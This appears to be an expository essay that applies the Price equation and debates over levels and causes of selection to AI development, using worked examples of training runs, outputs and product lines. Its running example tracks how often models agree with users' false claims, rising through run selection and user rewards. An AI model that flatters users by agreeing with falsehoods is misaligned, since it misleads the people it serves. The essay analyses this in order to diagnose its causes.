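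When the units are output types, z is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. Agreeing answers grow from 0.25 to 0.50 of all answers, so their fitness is 2. The rest shrink from 0.75 to 0.50, so their fitness is 2/3. The average of w times z is 0.25 × 2 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 × 0 = 0.50, and subtracting the old mean of z, 0.25, gives a selection term of 0.25. Neither type changes its trait value, so the within-unit term is zero.

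The selection term in each row covers only selection among the units in that row. A developer who read the terms as a list of causes might wrongly conclude from the product line's row that only training mattered, and from the output types' row that only selection did. The three rows are compatible, and an extended form of the equation shows how they are related.

### Dividing the change inside a unit

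The extended form of the Price equation applies the equation again to each unit's Δz, treating the unit as a population of parts. Price published this form in 1972, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed it in 1975. According to Frank, essentially all modern work on group selection is based on it. That work studies animals that compete both within their groups and as groups.

Let unit i consist of parts numbered j. The unit's trait zᵢ is the average of its parts' traits zᵢⱼ, weighted by each part's share of the unit. Let wᵢⱼ be a part's share of the unit's descendants divided by its share of the unit, so that these values average 1 within each unit. Then

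Δzᵢ = Covᵢ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ) + Eᵢ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ)

where the subscript on Cov and E means that they cover only the parts of unit i. Substituting this into the ordinary equation gives

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Covᵢ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)) + E(wᵢ Eᵢ(wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ))

The three terms are selection among units, selection among parts within units, and change within the parts. If the parts have parts of their own, the last term can be divided again.

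In the example, the units are runs, and their parts are agreeing answers and other answers. Only runs C and D contribute to the second term, because A and B have a fitness of zero.

| Run | Agreeing share before | Agreeing share after | wᵢⱼ of agreeing answers | wᵢⱼ of other answers | Covariance within the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 4/3 | 6/7 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 3/2 | 2/3 | 0.20 |

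Weighting the covariances by the runs' fitness gives (2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20)/4 = 0.15. The third term is zero because answers keep their trait values. The rise of 0.25 is therefore 0.10 from selection among runs plus 0.15 from selection among answers within runs. An analyst who uses runs as the unit would classify that 0.15 as within-unit change, while one who uses outputs would classify it as selection.

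The product line is one level above the run. Selection is zero among product lines, 0.10 among runs within the line and 0.15 among answers within runs. In each row of the first table, the selection term is the sum of these amounts down to the level of that row's unit, and the within-unit term includes everything below that level.

The fitness of 2 for agreeing answers is also an average over the runs. An agreeing answer from C has a total fitness of 2 × 4/3, or about 2.7, and one from D has 2 × 3/2, or 3. Agreeing answers from A and B have a total fitness of zero.

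Mann shows that an analyst can also make the division from the bottom up, by grouping outputs into runs and splitting the selection term into a part between groups and a part within them. In one extreme case Mann describes, each group contains only one type, so all the selection is between groups. In the other, all the selection is within groups, because every group has the same mixture of types and choosing among them cannot change the overall mixture. For example, if the outputs of every run agree with false claims at the same rate, a developer cannot reduce that rate by choosing a different run.

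Selection at two levels can also work in opposite directions. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, gives the example of yeast cells with shortened mitochondrial genomes. These genomes copy themselves faster than full-length ones and spread within a cell, but they lower the cell's fitness. Similarly, suppose the developer had noticed the problem and kept two copies each of A and B instead of C and D, but rewards from users then raised agreement by an average of 0.15. Selection among runs would be −0.10, and selection among answers within runs would be +0.15. An analyst who counted only output types would report a selection term of +0.05 and could easily miss that the developer's choice of runs had reduced agreement.

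### When the levels do not fit together

Mann's version requires each part to belong to exactly one unit, and the part's descendants to belong to that unit's descendants. The type "agreeing answers" does not meet this condition, because all four runs produce such answers. The calculation above worked because it treated agreeing answers from C and from D as separate parts. Splitting them this way did not change the total selection term, because every agreeing answer has the same trait value.

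The choice of unit makes a difference when the trait varies within a type. In an invented example, runs G and H each produce half of all answers. G agrees with false claims in 0.20 of its answers and H in 0.40. Long answers make up 80 per cent of G's output and 20 per cent of H's, but length has no effect on agreement within either run. When the developer discards G, the mean rate of agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

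| Order of levels | Selection among runs | Selection among lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, divided by length | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lengths, divided by run | 0.064 | 0.036 |

When the upper-level units are answer lengths, long answers start with an agreement rate of 0.24 and short ones with 0.36, because most of the short ones come from H. Discarding G cuts the share of long answers from 0.50 to 0.20. If the agreement rate for each length stayed the same, this would raise the mean from 0.30 to 0.336, so selection among lengths contributes 0.036. The remaining 0.064 comes from losing G's answers within each length.

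Both rows satisfy the recursive equation, but they give different amounts for selection among runs. When neither level contains the other, the equation does not determine which should be the higher level. The same problem arises in deployment if two products use the same model and each also uses models of its own.

The division also has to stop, as Mann notes, where a trait is no longer an aggregate of the traits of the parts. For example, suppose a developer measures consistency, the probability that two answers to the same yes-or-no question match. A run that answers yes half the time has a consistency of 0.50. If training makes it answer yes 90 per cent of the time, its consistency rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With runs as units, the within-unit change is 0.32, but it cannot be divided among answers because a single answer has no consistency.

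An analyst could use pairs of answers as the units. Matching pairs would then grow from 0.50 to 0.82 of all pairs, and the whole increase of 0.32 would count as selection. That calculation is correct, but training may have rewarded individual answers, not pairs.

The recursive equation also cannot resolve a dispute about descent. Assigning all four later models to D by resemblance gave terms of 0.15 and 0.10, which also add up to the 0.25 in the output types' row. Agreement with that row therefore does not support either mapping.

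### The time between counts

Counting at different times can change the terms even if the units and records of descent stay the same. Suppose the developer of runs A to D adds a second round that keeps only D's descendants and involves no training. The mean rises from 0.50 to 0.60. An analyst can calculate the terms for each round and add them up, or compare the four original runs directly with the final models.

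| Comparison | Selection term | Within-unit term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Second round | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sum of both rounds | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Start to end | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

In the direct comparison, every final model descends from D, so D has a fitness of 4 and the other runs have a fitness of 0. The selection term is D's original rate minus the original mean, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The within-unit term is D's change, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

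The two methods classify 0.05 of the change differently, for the same reason as in population-based training. Training had changed D more than C before the developer chose between their descendants. The sum counts the effect of that extra change as selection, while the direct comparison includes it in the within-unit term.

More generally, if Δz₁ is the change along each line in the first round and w₂ is fitness in the second, the summed selection term exceeds the direct one by

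Cov(w₂, Δz₁)

where the covariance is taken over the models that existed between the rounds. Here it is (0 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.20)/2 − 0.15 = 0.05. The methods agree if the first round's training changed every line by the same amount, or if the second choice had nothing to do with how much each line had changed.

The difference can also reverse the sign of the selection term. In the earlier example, a direct comparison gave a selection term of −0.10 because the developer kept run P, which started as the less accurate run. If the analyst also measures the runs after training but before the choice, when P's accuracy is 0.70 and Q's is 0.50, the selection term is +0.10 and the within-unit term falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

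Adding up the rounds shows what the successive choices did to the models available at the time, while comparing start and end shows how far the final result depended on differences among the original runs. The sum also requires more records, because a model that enters after the first count and disappears before the last is included once as an entrant and once as a discarded unit. Such a model has no effect on the start-to-end comparison.

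Time also affects how much change each level contributes. Frank points out that the change within groups increasingly dominates as their parts go through more rounds of selection per round of selection among groups, at least when group size is limited. A developer may make thousands of training updates between decisions about which runs to keep. If those updates consistently favour agreement, the within-unit term for runs can become much larger than the change the developer can produce by choosing among runs.

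### Music chosen by listeners

Few studies have measured both terms of the Price equation over many generations for things that people make. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes one exception, a computer music experiment called DarwinTunes. The units were loops, short pieces of repeating sound. The program controlled their reproduction, so every loop's parents were known. According to Inside Science, the loops lasted eight seconds and the program built the first ones from sine waves.

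The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the population had 100 loops, which began as random noise, and that website visitors rated them from 1 to 5. Each loop had a digital genome, a set of instructions that determined its sound. The program combined the genomes of two well-rated loops to make a new one, added random mutations and removed loops with poor ratings. In all, 6,931 listeners took part over 2,513 generations.

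*Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory* (Baravalle and Luque, 2022) contains the fullest philosophical discussion of the result. The loops' average musical appeal, estimated from ratings, rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then fluctuated around a steady level. During the rise, selection by listeners outweighed any losses between parents and offspring. Appeal could have levelled off either because listeners stopped favouring some loops over others, which would have made the selection term small, or because the selection term stayed positive while the within-unit term became negative by the same amount.

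MacCallum and colleagues measured two features that listeners liked in musical loops, chord clarity and rhythm. Selection for these features seems not to have weakened when the loops' evolution reached a plateau. They attributed most of the slowdown to less faithful transmission, meaning that the offspring of good loops increasingly failed to match their parents. Bashir's evolutionary algorithm had reached a similar plateau.

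The researchers thought the losses grew because chords and rhythm had come to depend on each other. Early on, a loop with one attractive feature could pass it on and still sound better than most. Later, the best loops depended on particular combinations, which were often broken up when two genomes were mixed. As Baravalle and Luque argue, the equation narrowed the search for this cause, because once the researchers knew that selection was still acting, they had reason to look for something that opposed it. The equation did not identify the cause itself.

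When whole loops are the units, the damage done by mixing genomes is within-unit change. It is hard to recast that damage as selection by treating the separate instructions in the genomes as units, because listeners rated only whole loops. If an instruction sounds good in one combination and bad in another, it has no appeal of its own, and a loop's appeal is not an average over its instructions.

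The plateau is also an extreme case of how summing the terms over generations differs from comparing the first generation directly with the last. Suppose selection added 0.05 rating points in every generation and mixing removed 0.05. Over 1,000 generations, the terms would sum to +50 and −50 on a 1-to-5 scale. In a direct comparison, the selection term could not exceed the gap between the best original loop and the original mean, which is at most 4 points. The summed selection term measures how much selection offset the losses from mixing, so it can be large even if the music did not improve.

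Mirmomeni and colleagues made a comparable measurement with self-replicating programs, treating 400 births, the size of the population, as one generation. They calculated the terms for three traits and found strong selection for the amount of information a program's code contained about its environment, weak selection for code length, and none for a marker designed to have no effect. Selection on a trait could also change sign during an experiment, so a single figure for the whole period may hide phases of selection in opposite directions.

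In the letter *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) questioned how far the DarwinTunes result applies to real culture. They objected that the design made changes between parents and offspring rare and random, which ensured that selection would account for most of the evolution. People who learn a tune change it in consistent directions. The letter cites experiments in which volunteers learned an artificial language from one another without selection, and the language still acquired basic properties of real languages.

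*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learns from five earlier ones, and the trait is how unpredictable a song is. Average unpredictability falls along almost the same curve in all three simulations, but for different reasons.

| How singers learn | Selection term | Within-unit term |
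|---|---|---|
| They prefer teachers with simpler songs and copy without bias | Negative | About zero |
| They pick teachers at random and simplify what they hear | About zero | Negative |
| They prefer teachers with complex songs but simplify them | Positive | Negative and larger |

Nettle names the DarwinTunes paper as an example of assuming that a steady trend in culture must be due to selection. The warning is fair for music in general, where nobody has recorded who learned from whom, but less fair to the experiment, because its software recorded parentage and the researchers measured both terms. The letter's objection to the design is harder to answer, and it also applies to searches in which a language model rewrites prompts or programs, since those changes are neither rare nor random. It therefore isn't safe to assume that selection produces the gains in such a search and rewriting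 the losses, as in DarwinTunes, and a graph of rising scores can't show whether they do.

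## Whether the two terms measure separate causes

For runs A to D, the Price equation divides the rise of 0.25 into a selection term of 0.10 and a within-unit term of 0.15. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), the philosophers Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka argue that treating the terms as separate causes requires assumptions from outside the equation. They say that dividing a change by cause is more like asking where the money in a purse came from than sorting it into coins and notes. On their view, a developer would need such assumptions to conclude that choosing C and D caused 0.10 of the rise and that further training caused 0.15.

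The two terms of the Price equation may not measure separate causes. A trait can covary with fitness without affecting it, since something else may have affected both. And even if selection and training are the only causes, their contributions need not add up to the total change.

### Fitness in both terms

Fitness appears in both Cov(w, z) and E(w Δz), so a different choice of runs can change both terms. If the developer had made four copies of D and trained them in the same way, the selection term would have been 0.15 and the within-unit term would have been 0.20, which is 0.05 higher even though the training was the same.

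Some biologists prefer the form that helped to explain the Huxley-Gödel Machine's searches, in which w appears only once:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz)

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022), for example, combines it with explicit models of cause and effect. However, z′ is the trait after training, so the covariance now includes some of what training did. Altenberg's split of the within-unit term keeps the shared part separate:

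Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz)

Okasha and Otsuka give these terms a causal meaning by asking what the change would have been without one of the processes. Removing training means setting every Δz to zero and leaving fitness alone, which reduces the change by Cov(w, Δz) + E(Δz), the ordinary within-unit term. Removing selection means giving every unit a fitness of 1 and leaving z and Δz alone. This reduces the change by Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, Δz), which equals Cov(w, z′). Both reductions include Cov(w, Δz), so they add up to the total change only when that covariance is zero.

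How to remove selection is less obvious than how to remove training. If the developer had kept A and D, or B and C, the selection term would also have been zero, because each pair averages 0.25. Okasha and Otsuka choose equal fitness because it is the simplest change that removes every difference in fitness. Their choice assumes that a unit's fitness does not affect its Δz, since otherwise equalising fitness would change Δz too. They consider this assumption realistic for organisms, but developers often violate it.

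### Discarded runs

A discarded unit's Δz has no effect on the ordinary equation, but it affects the terms of the other two forms because E(Δz) weights discarded and kept units equally. The analyst therefore has to assume something about A and B.

| Assumed change in A and B | E(Δz) | Cov(w, Δz) | Cov(w, z′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 0.15 each, the average for C and D | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
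| 0.30 each | 0.225 | −0.075 | 0.025 |

The last column is the selection term of the alternative form, and it varies sevenfold with an assumption about training that never took place.

Price assigned discarded units a change of zero. Okasha and Otsuka object that this amounts to assuming those units would have passed on their traits perfectly, which is as implausible for models in training as it is for organisms. For causal questions, they favour using the change that the unit would have undergone if it had left descendants. Nobody can observe that change in nature, so they suggest estimating it from the units that did leave descendants, assuming that all units follow the same causal pattern.

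That assumption is risky when a developer has deliberately kept unusual runs. C started at 0.30 and rose by 0.10, while D started at 0.40 and rose by 0.20. A straight line through these two points predicts that training would have lowered A by 0.10 and left B unchanged. If training would have raised both by 0.30, the line gives a Cov(w, z′) of 0.20 when the correct value is 0.025.

The problem grows with the number of rejected candidates. Suppose a developer keeps four of 100 runs, copies each equally often and raises z by 0.15 in every copy through training. If the analyst assigns no change to the other 96, E(Δz) is only 0.006 and Cov(w, Δz) is 0.144, so the alternative form includes almost the whole effect of training in its selection term. If the analyst assigns them the survivors' average change, E(Δz) is 0.15 and the covariance is zero.

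### A two-by-two experiment

A developer who saved the weights of A and B can still train them, whereas a biologist can't bring back an animal that died young to see what its offspring would have been like. Suppose the developer trains both models and each one's rate of agreement rises by 0.30, to 0.40 and 0.50. The experiment then has four conditions, with these mean rates of agreement.

| Models | No further training | Further training |
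|---|---|---|
| All four runs | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Two copies each of C and D | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Choosing C and D adds 0.10 without training but only 0.025 with it. Training adds 0.225 to the full set of runs but only 0.15 to the copies of C and D. The interaction is the result of doing both, minus the results of doing each alone, plus the result of doing neither:

0.50 − 0.35 − 0.475 + 0.25 = −0.075

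This equals Cov(w, Δz) under the last assumption in the earlier table. It is negative because training raised agreement most in the runs the developer would have discarded. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the losses from two ablations added up to more than the total gain.

The experiment shows how much a different test for choosing runs would have lowered the final rate, which the ordinary equation does not show. Keeping all four runs would have lowered it only from 0.50 to 0.475, and keeping A and B, the least agreeable runs at the start, would have lowered it only to 0.45. Either change would have removed less of the rise than the two fifths a reader might expect from the selection term of 0.10, because most of the problem lies in the training.

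These conclusions apply only to these runs and this training procedure. Confirming them also requires repeated trials, since changing only the random seed can change a model's behaviour. The developer could train a random sample of the 96 discarded runs to get an unbiased estimate of their average change, using a fraction of the compute needed to train all 96.

### When selection changes the training

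The experiment gave every model the same amount of training. Suppose instead that the developer has a fixed computing budget, discards A and B, and continues C and D without copying them. C and D each get twice as much training as they would if all four models continued. If doubling the training doubles each model's change, C reaches 0.50 and D reaches 0.80, for a mean of 0.65.

Discarding two runs now adds 0.65 − 0.475 = 0.175 compared with training all four. The developer cannot tell from the two-by-two experiment that most of this gain came from longer training. That requires a fifth condition, in which C and D get only the original amount of training. They average 0.50 there, so choosing them accounts for 0.50 − 0.475 = 0.025 of the gain, and the extra training that the choice made possible accounts for 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15.

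In this case, even the change that A would have undergone is ambiguous, because it depends on which other runs survive in the imagined case. If the developer had kept A along with C and D, three runs would have shared the budget. Keeping all four would have left less for each.

Training can also change which runs are selected. Suppose the developer keeps the two most agreeable runs. If the developer selects before training, those are C and D, which average 0.50 after training. If the developer selects after training, they are B and D, which average 0.55. The developer therefore has to decide whether to hold the selected runs or the selection rule fixed when comparing conditions with and without training.

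### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. He illustrated the distinction with a toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a container that holds balls of different sizes and colours and has four platforms, with narrower holes in the lower ones. If only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them are green, there has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because colour made no difference to which balls fell through.

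The Price equation's selection term measures selection of a trait. In an invented example from reinforcement learning, raters reward a warm tone and ignore whether a reply agrees with the user's false claim. But before training, most of the model's warm replies also agree with the claim.

| Reply | Share before | Fitness w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Warm, corrects | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
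| Plain, agrees | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Plain, corrects | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the selection term is 0.15 when the four replies are the units. Training did not change the rate of agreement within either kind of reply, which stayed at 80 per cent for warm replies and 20 per cent for plain ones. Agreement became more common only because it accompanied warmth. Telling the raters not to reward agreement would change nothing, since they already don't. Showing them more warm corrections would weaken the link between warmth and agreement.

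If every warm reply agreed with the user and every plain reply corrected them, we could not separate the two traits by analyzing the shares. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot distinguish traits that always occur together. Sober disagreed, pointing out that biologists do distinguish between traits that evolve because of selection for them and traits that evolve only because they are correlated with others. Fodor had suggested that our intuitions about the toy rest on what would have happened to a ball with the missing combination of features. A developer can create the missing combination by writing a warm correction and showing it to the raters.

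A trait can also correlate with fitness by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two kinds of plant whose seeds land at random on clean soil or soil containing lead. The lead stunts both kinds equally. If more seeds of one kind happen to land on the lead, that kind leaves fewer offspring, but natural selection has not favoured the other. Likewise, if the developer had drawn lots and happened to pick C and D, selection would not have favoured agreement.

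Developers are often better placed than field biologists to know what caused the differences in fitness. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a 2020 study of body mass in wild birds, notes that the necessary causal assumptions may be reasonable in artificial selection, where breeders use trait measurements to decide which animals reproduce. A developer who ranks runs by a written formula is in a similar position. Without such a record, the spread of agreement, for example, is not enough to show that users prefer it. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) rejects inferring the cause from the result in this way because it only gives the outcome another name. An explanation by selection has to support a claim about how the frequencies would have differed under a different selection pressure.

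### Selection among groups as a by-product

The same problem affects the extended equation, which separates selection among runs from selection among answers within runs. Okasha and Otsuka illustrate it with the biologist George Williams's example of deer. If fast deer survive better than slow ones, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer, but only because its individual members survive better.

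Suppose runs G and H each produce half of a set of answers, and that 0.20 of G's answers and 0.40 of H's agree with false claims. A developer keeps only the agreeing answers as training data, so a third of the data comes from G and two thirds from H. Agreement rises from 0.30 to 1, and the extended equation assigns 0.033 of the rise to selection among runs and 0.667 to selection among answers within runs. But the developer never compared the runs, and an agreeing answer from G was as likely to be kept as one from H.

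Contextual analysis can reveal this. It uses a regression to estimate how fitness varies with each predictor while the others stay constant. Here the predictors are an answer's own trait and the average trait of its run, and the run's average has no effect. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a paper from October 2026, holds that this method may represent the causes better in such cases, since the meaning of a division depends on the process that produced the data. Gardner objects that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit and so does not measure group selection in the traditional sense. The result is still useful to the developer because it shows that replacing H with another run would not change the filter that caused nearly all of the rise.

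The covariance can also be zero when the trait affects fitness. If agreeable runs score higher with users but tend to fail a safety test, the two effects on fitness may cancel out, making the selection term zero.

### Frank and the order of the steps

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, gives a simpler account of where causes enter. The mean trait is a sum of products of shares and trait values, and the standard rule for the change in a product gives

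Δz̄ = Σ Δqᵢzᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ

This is the Price equation, with Δqᵢ for the change in unit i's share. The first sum holds traits at their old values while the shares change, and the second holds the shares at their new values while the traits change. One can also expand the product in the opposite order:

Δz̄ = Σ Δqᵢz′ᵢ + Σ qᵢΔzᵢ

This is the alternative form, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz). In the experiment, the two equations correspond to two routes from 0.25 to 0.50. On the first route, choosing adds 0.10 and training then adds 0.15. On the second, training adds 0.225 and the same choice then adds 0.025. Averaging the routes gives 0.0625 for selection and 0.1875 for training. These averages sum to the total change of 0.25, but neither is the effect of any single step in the experiment.

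Frank considers the algebra purely descriptive. It acquires causal meaning when someone interprets regression coefficients as effects and decides what to hold fixed in a what-if comparison. What to hold fixed depends on the question. The geneticist Ronald Fisher isolated natural selection by letting gene frequencies change while holding each gene's average effect on fitness constant. Economists use the same algebra to divide the gap in average pay between two groups into a part from differences in characteristics such as education and a part from differences in the pay that goes with those characteristics. They often care most about the second part, because it may reveal discrimination.

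Some people find it useful to isolate one force from the rest of a system, and others find it misleading. Frank sees no way to settle this dispute and recommends understanding both views. He also suggests that Okasha, Otsuka and others built elaborate formalisms to reach an insight that follows from the product rule. The rule shortens the algebra, but it cannot show whether an experimenter could hold one factor fixed while changing the other, which is the main difficulty in the case of the shared computing budget.

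### Hidden common causes

Okasha and Otsuka represent causal assumptions as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. In their basic graph, a parent's trait z affects both its fitness w and its descendants' trait z′, but no arrow runs from w to z′. They then divide Cov(w, z′) further:

Cov(w, z′) = Cov(w, z) × Cov(z, z′)/Var(z) + Cov(ε_w, ε_z′)

The ratio is the slope of a line that predicts z′ from z. Biologists call this slope heritability. The ε terms are the parts of w and z′ that a straight-line relation with z does not explain. In the experiment with A and B trained, the slope is 0.5, so two runs that differ by 0.10 at the start are predicted to differ by 0.05 on average after training. The calculation is 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.025. Because the selection term is multiplied by the slope, it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

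In a set of four runs, the last term can differ from zero by chance. In a large population, a nonzero value may indicate a hidden common cause. Okasha and Otsuka give the example of a gene that increases fertility but also leads animals into a high-radiation region, where the radiation affects both their survival and their offspring's mutations. In machine learning, an unrecorded difference in data cleaning might make a run both do well on the developer's test and change more in later training.

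Okasha and Otsuka set this last term to zero for most of their analysis, for simplicity. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises them for this because he thinks they give reason to apply the equation to cases where hidden common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, and then ignore the problem. He also considers their counterfactual account poorly justified and proposes using partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side instead. A partial derivative measures how much a result changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay the same.

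For the four runs, the derivative of the later mean with respect to C's Δz is C's final share, 0.5, so if training had raised C's Δz by another 0.01, the later mean would have risen by 0.005. Moving 0.01 of the final population from D's descendants to C's would have lowered the mean by 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.002. These figures are useful to someone considering a small adjustment. But predicting the effect of shifting share towards A would still require knowing how A would respond to training, and holding Δz constant assumes that changing a run's share would not change its training.

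Glymour's objection about hidden causes is strongest when an analyst has only records of past choices. It is weaker against the two-by-two experiment, because the developer trains all four runs regardless of their hidden properties. The gap between 0.475 and 0.50 is therefore a real difference between two sets of trained models, even if nobody knows why A and B responded more than C and D.

### Many equations for the same change

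The economist Matthijs van Veelen makes a different criticism in *The problem with the price equation* (2020). He argues that the equation's terms lose their meaning when analysts apply it without any assumption about how traits affect fitness. He mainly criticizes the regression form, in which the selection term is a slope multiplied by a variance.

Van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* (2025), shows that every statistical model of fitness leads to its own version of the Price equation if the model includes a constant and a term proportional to the trait. The analyst fits the model to the data and replaces each unit's actual fitness with the fitted value. All these versions are exact, so exactness can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

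The warm and plain replies illustrate the argument. Let z be 1 for agreement and u be 1 for warmth. A model that includes only agreement has a slope of 0.6, and a model that includes both traits has a slope of 0 for agreement and 1 for warmth. The variance of agreement is 0.25 and its covariance with warmth is 0.15, so the selection term is

0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 in the model with agreement alone

0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 in the model with both traits

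Both models give the right total, but the slope of 0.6 wrongly suggests that raters reward agreement. Van Veelen treats a coefficient that changes with the makeup of the population as a sign that the model leaves something out. If all four kinds of reply had started with equal shares, the slope for agreement alone would have been 0 instead of 0.6, while the slopes in the fuller model would have stayed the same.

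Van Veelen also demonstrates the problem with simulated data on 27,500 parents, whose expected number of offspring depended on the square of a genetic score, with no linear term. A straight-line model nevertheless gave a coefficient of 0.984 for the score. A model that also included the square gave coefficients of 0.040 for the score and 0.944 for its square, close to the true values of 0 and 1. He recommends choosing among models with ordinary statistical tests.

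Such tests need enough data, even when the analyst has observed the whole population. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) imagines two parents. One has a gene and two offspring, and the other has neither. The slope of fitness on the gene is exactly 2, but two individuals are too few to establish the gene's effect on fitness. Similarly, a developer with complete records of only four runs has too little data to estimate how agreement affects a run's chance of being kept.

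Gardner again answers that the equation only defines selection, so a badly fitting line does no harm. He values one definition for every case because biologists spent decades arguing over whether kin selection or group selection explains altruism when, in his view, both are ways of dividing the same covariance. Van Veelen accepts that all the rival versions give the correct direction of selection, but he thinks that only a well-chosen model describes how selection works.

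The two positions disagree more about the selection term's coefficients than about the term itself. A reviewer of the 2025 paper pointed out that replacing actual fitness with fitted fitness does not make the covariance form more general, and van Veelen agreed, because the covariance is the same for every model in the set. The selection term of 0.15 for agreement is therefore correct whichever model the developer prefers. To decide whether to change how raters respond to tone or to agreement, the developer needs the coefficients, and getting them requires choosing a model and testing it.

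## What would justify one choice of unit over another

The Price equation gives the right total for every choice of unit, so the algebra gives a developer no reason to count runs instead of outputs or products. There are three possible views on how to choose a unit. The permissive view is that any two collections will do if a mapping connects them. The Darwinian view is that units should vary, reproduce and inherit, and that some do so more fully than others. The practical view is that the unit should be something that someone can act on.

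### Any two collections with a mapping

Borgstede takes the permissive view furthest, because his version of the equation holds for any two sets of measurements and any links between them. In one of his examples, an evaporating liquid, the units are the particles at the surface and the trait is their kinetic energy. Particles with more energy are more likely to escape, so energy and fitness covary negatively and the liquid cools. Borgstede calls this a genuine selection process, although particles do not reproduce.

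Frank wrote in 1998 that the choice between ways of dividing a change is partly a matter of taste, and that arguing over which is true is fruitless. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) quotes this passage and disagrees, arguing that each trait has a proper level of selection, which we can find if we know enough about causes.

The permissive view avoids disputes about what counts as "selection". But it allows the mapping by member name in population-based training, which counts the effects of copying as effects of training. An analyst who wants to know what training did needs a reason to reject that mapping.

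### Variation, reproduction and heredity

The Darwinian answer relies on the three conditions that Hendrycks applied to AI systems: variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and heredity. They come from Lewontin's "The Units of Selection" (1970), which defined heredity as a correlation between parents' and offspring's contributions to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this definition is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation even if height then stops affecting fitness. Lewontin's later version requires only that the trait be heritable. Godfrey-Smith also sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection, so a developer's deliberate choices can meet the conditions.

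*Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2021) summarises the scheme in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which treats these conditions as matters of degree. In a population that fully meets the conditions, selection can help explain where new traits come from, but in one that barely meets them, selection explains only why some existing traits became more common.

By this standard, the best units in machine learning are sets of weights in population-based training and agent programs in an archive. They vary, some leave more copies than others, and each copy starts with its parent's weights or code. Fine-tuned models also inherit weights, though their behaviour may change greatly. Output types and products rank lower, because one reply does not produce another and products mostly persist rather than reproduce. A single training run does not qualify because it has nothing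 to compete with.

### Whether persistence counts as reproduction

A checkpoint that a developer keeps, a model that stays in service and an output type that recurs all have a fitness above zero, even though none of them makes anything new. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (Duthie and Luque, 2024) defines an individual's fitness, before any division by the average, as its births minus its death plus one. A checkpoint that stays on the disk without being copied has a fitness of 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and one that is copied once and then deleted has a fitness of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the equation treats the two cases alike.

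Philosophers disagree about whether differences in survival alone are enough for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. He regards this culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient by itself. He adds that when generations overlap, it is pointless to ask for the shortest period that counts as a case of natural selection.

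Frédéric Bouchard argued that evolutionary success means lasting, and that reproduction is only one way to last. His example is the quaking aspen, which can spread over 100 acres by sending up new trunks from a shared root system. Papale replies that trunks that give rise to more trunks are reproducing, so the example does not show natural selection without reproduction.

In *From survivors to replicators*, Bourrat (2014) uses a clearer case, the weathering of granite. Quartz grains outlast feldspar grains, so beaches end up mostly quartz. Bourrat also simulated 5,000 units that had different chances of surviving each time step and could not reproduce. The population soon died out. Such populations seldom last long enough to accumulate several useful changes, so Bourrat calls selection without reproduction weak. He still regards it as the same process as ordinary natural selection.

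In *Populations without Reproduction*, Charbonneau (2014) argued that a population can evolve by natural selection if it has only a supply of new members and some way to retain the effects of earlier selection. In a thought experiment, a researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. The researcher records each type's share of the survivors in a spreadsheet, then makes a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium has a parent. Papale builds on this idea, arguing that retention and variation in fitness are enough for minimal natural selection, while the full form, which can produce adaptations, also requires the population to replenish itself.

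Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reject the spreadsheet case because the researcher does all the work. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people underwater. They limit their argument to biology and leave open whether cultural evolution needs parents.

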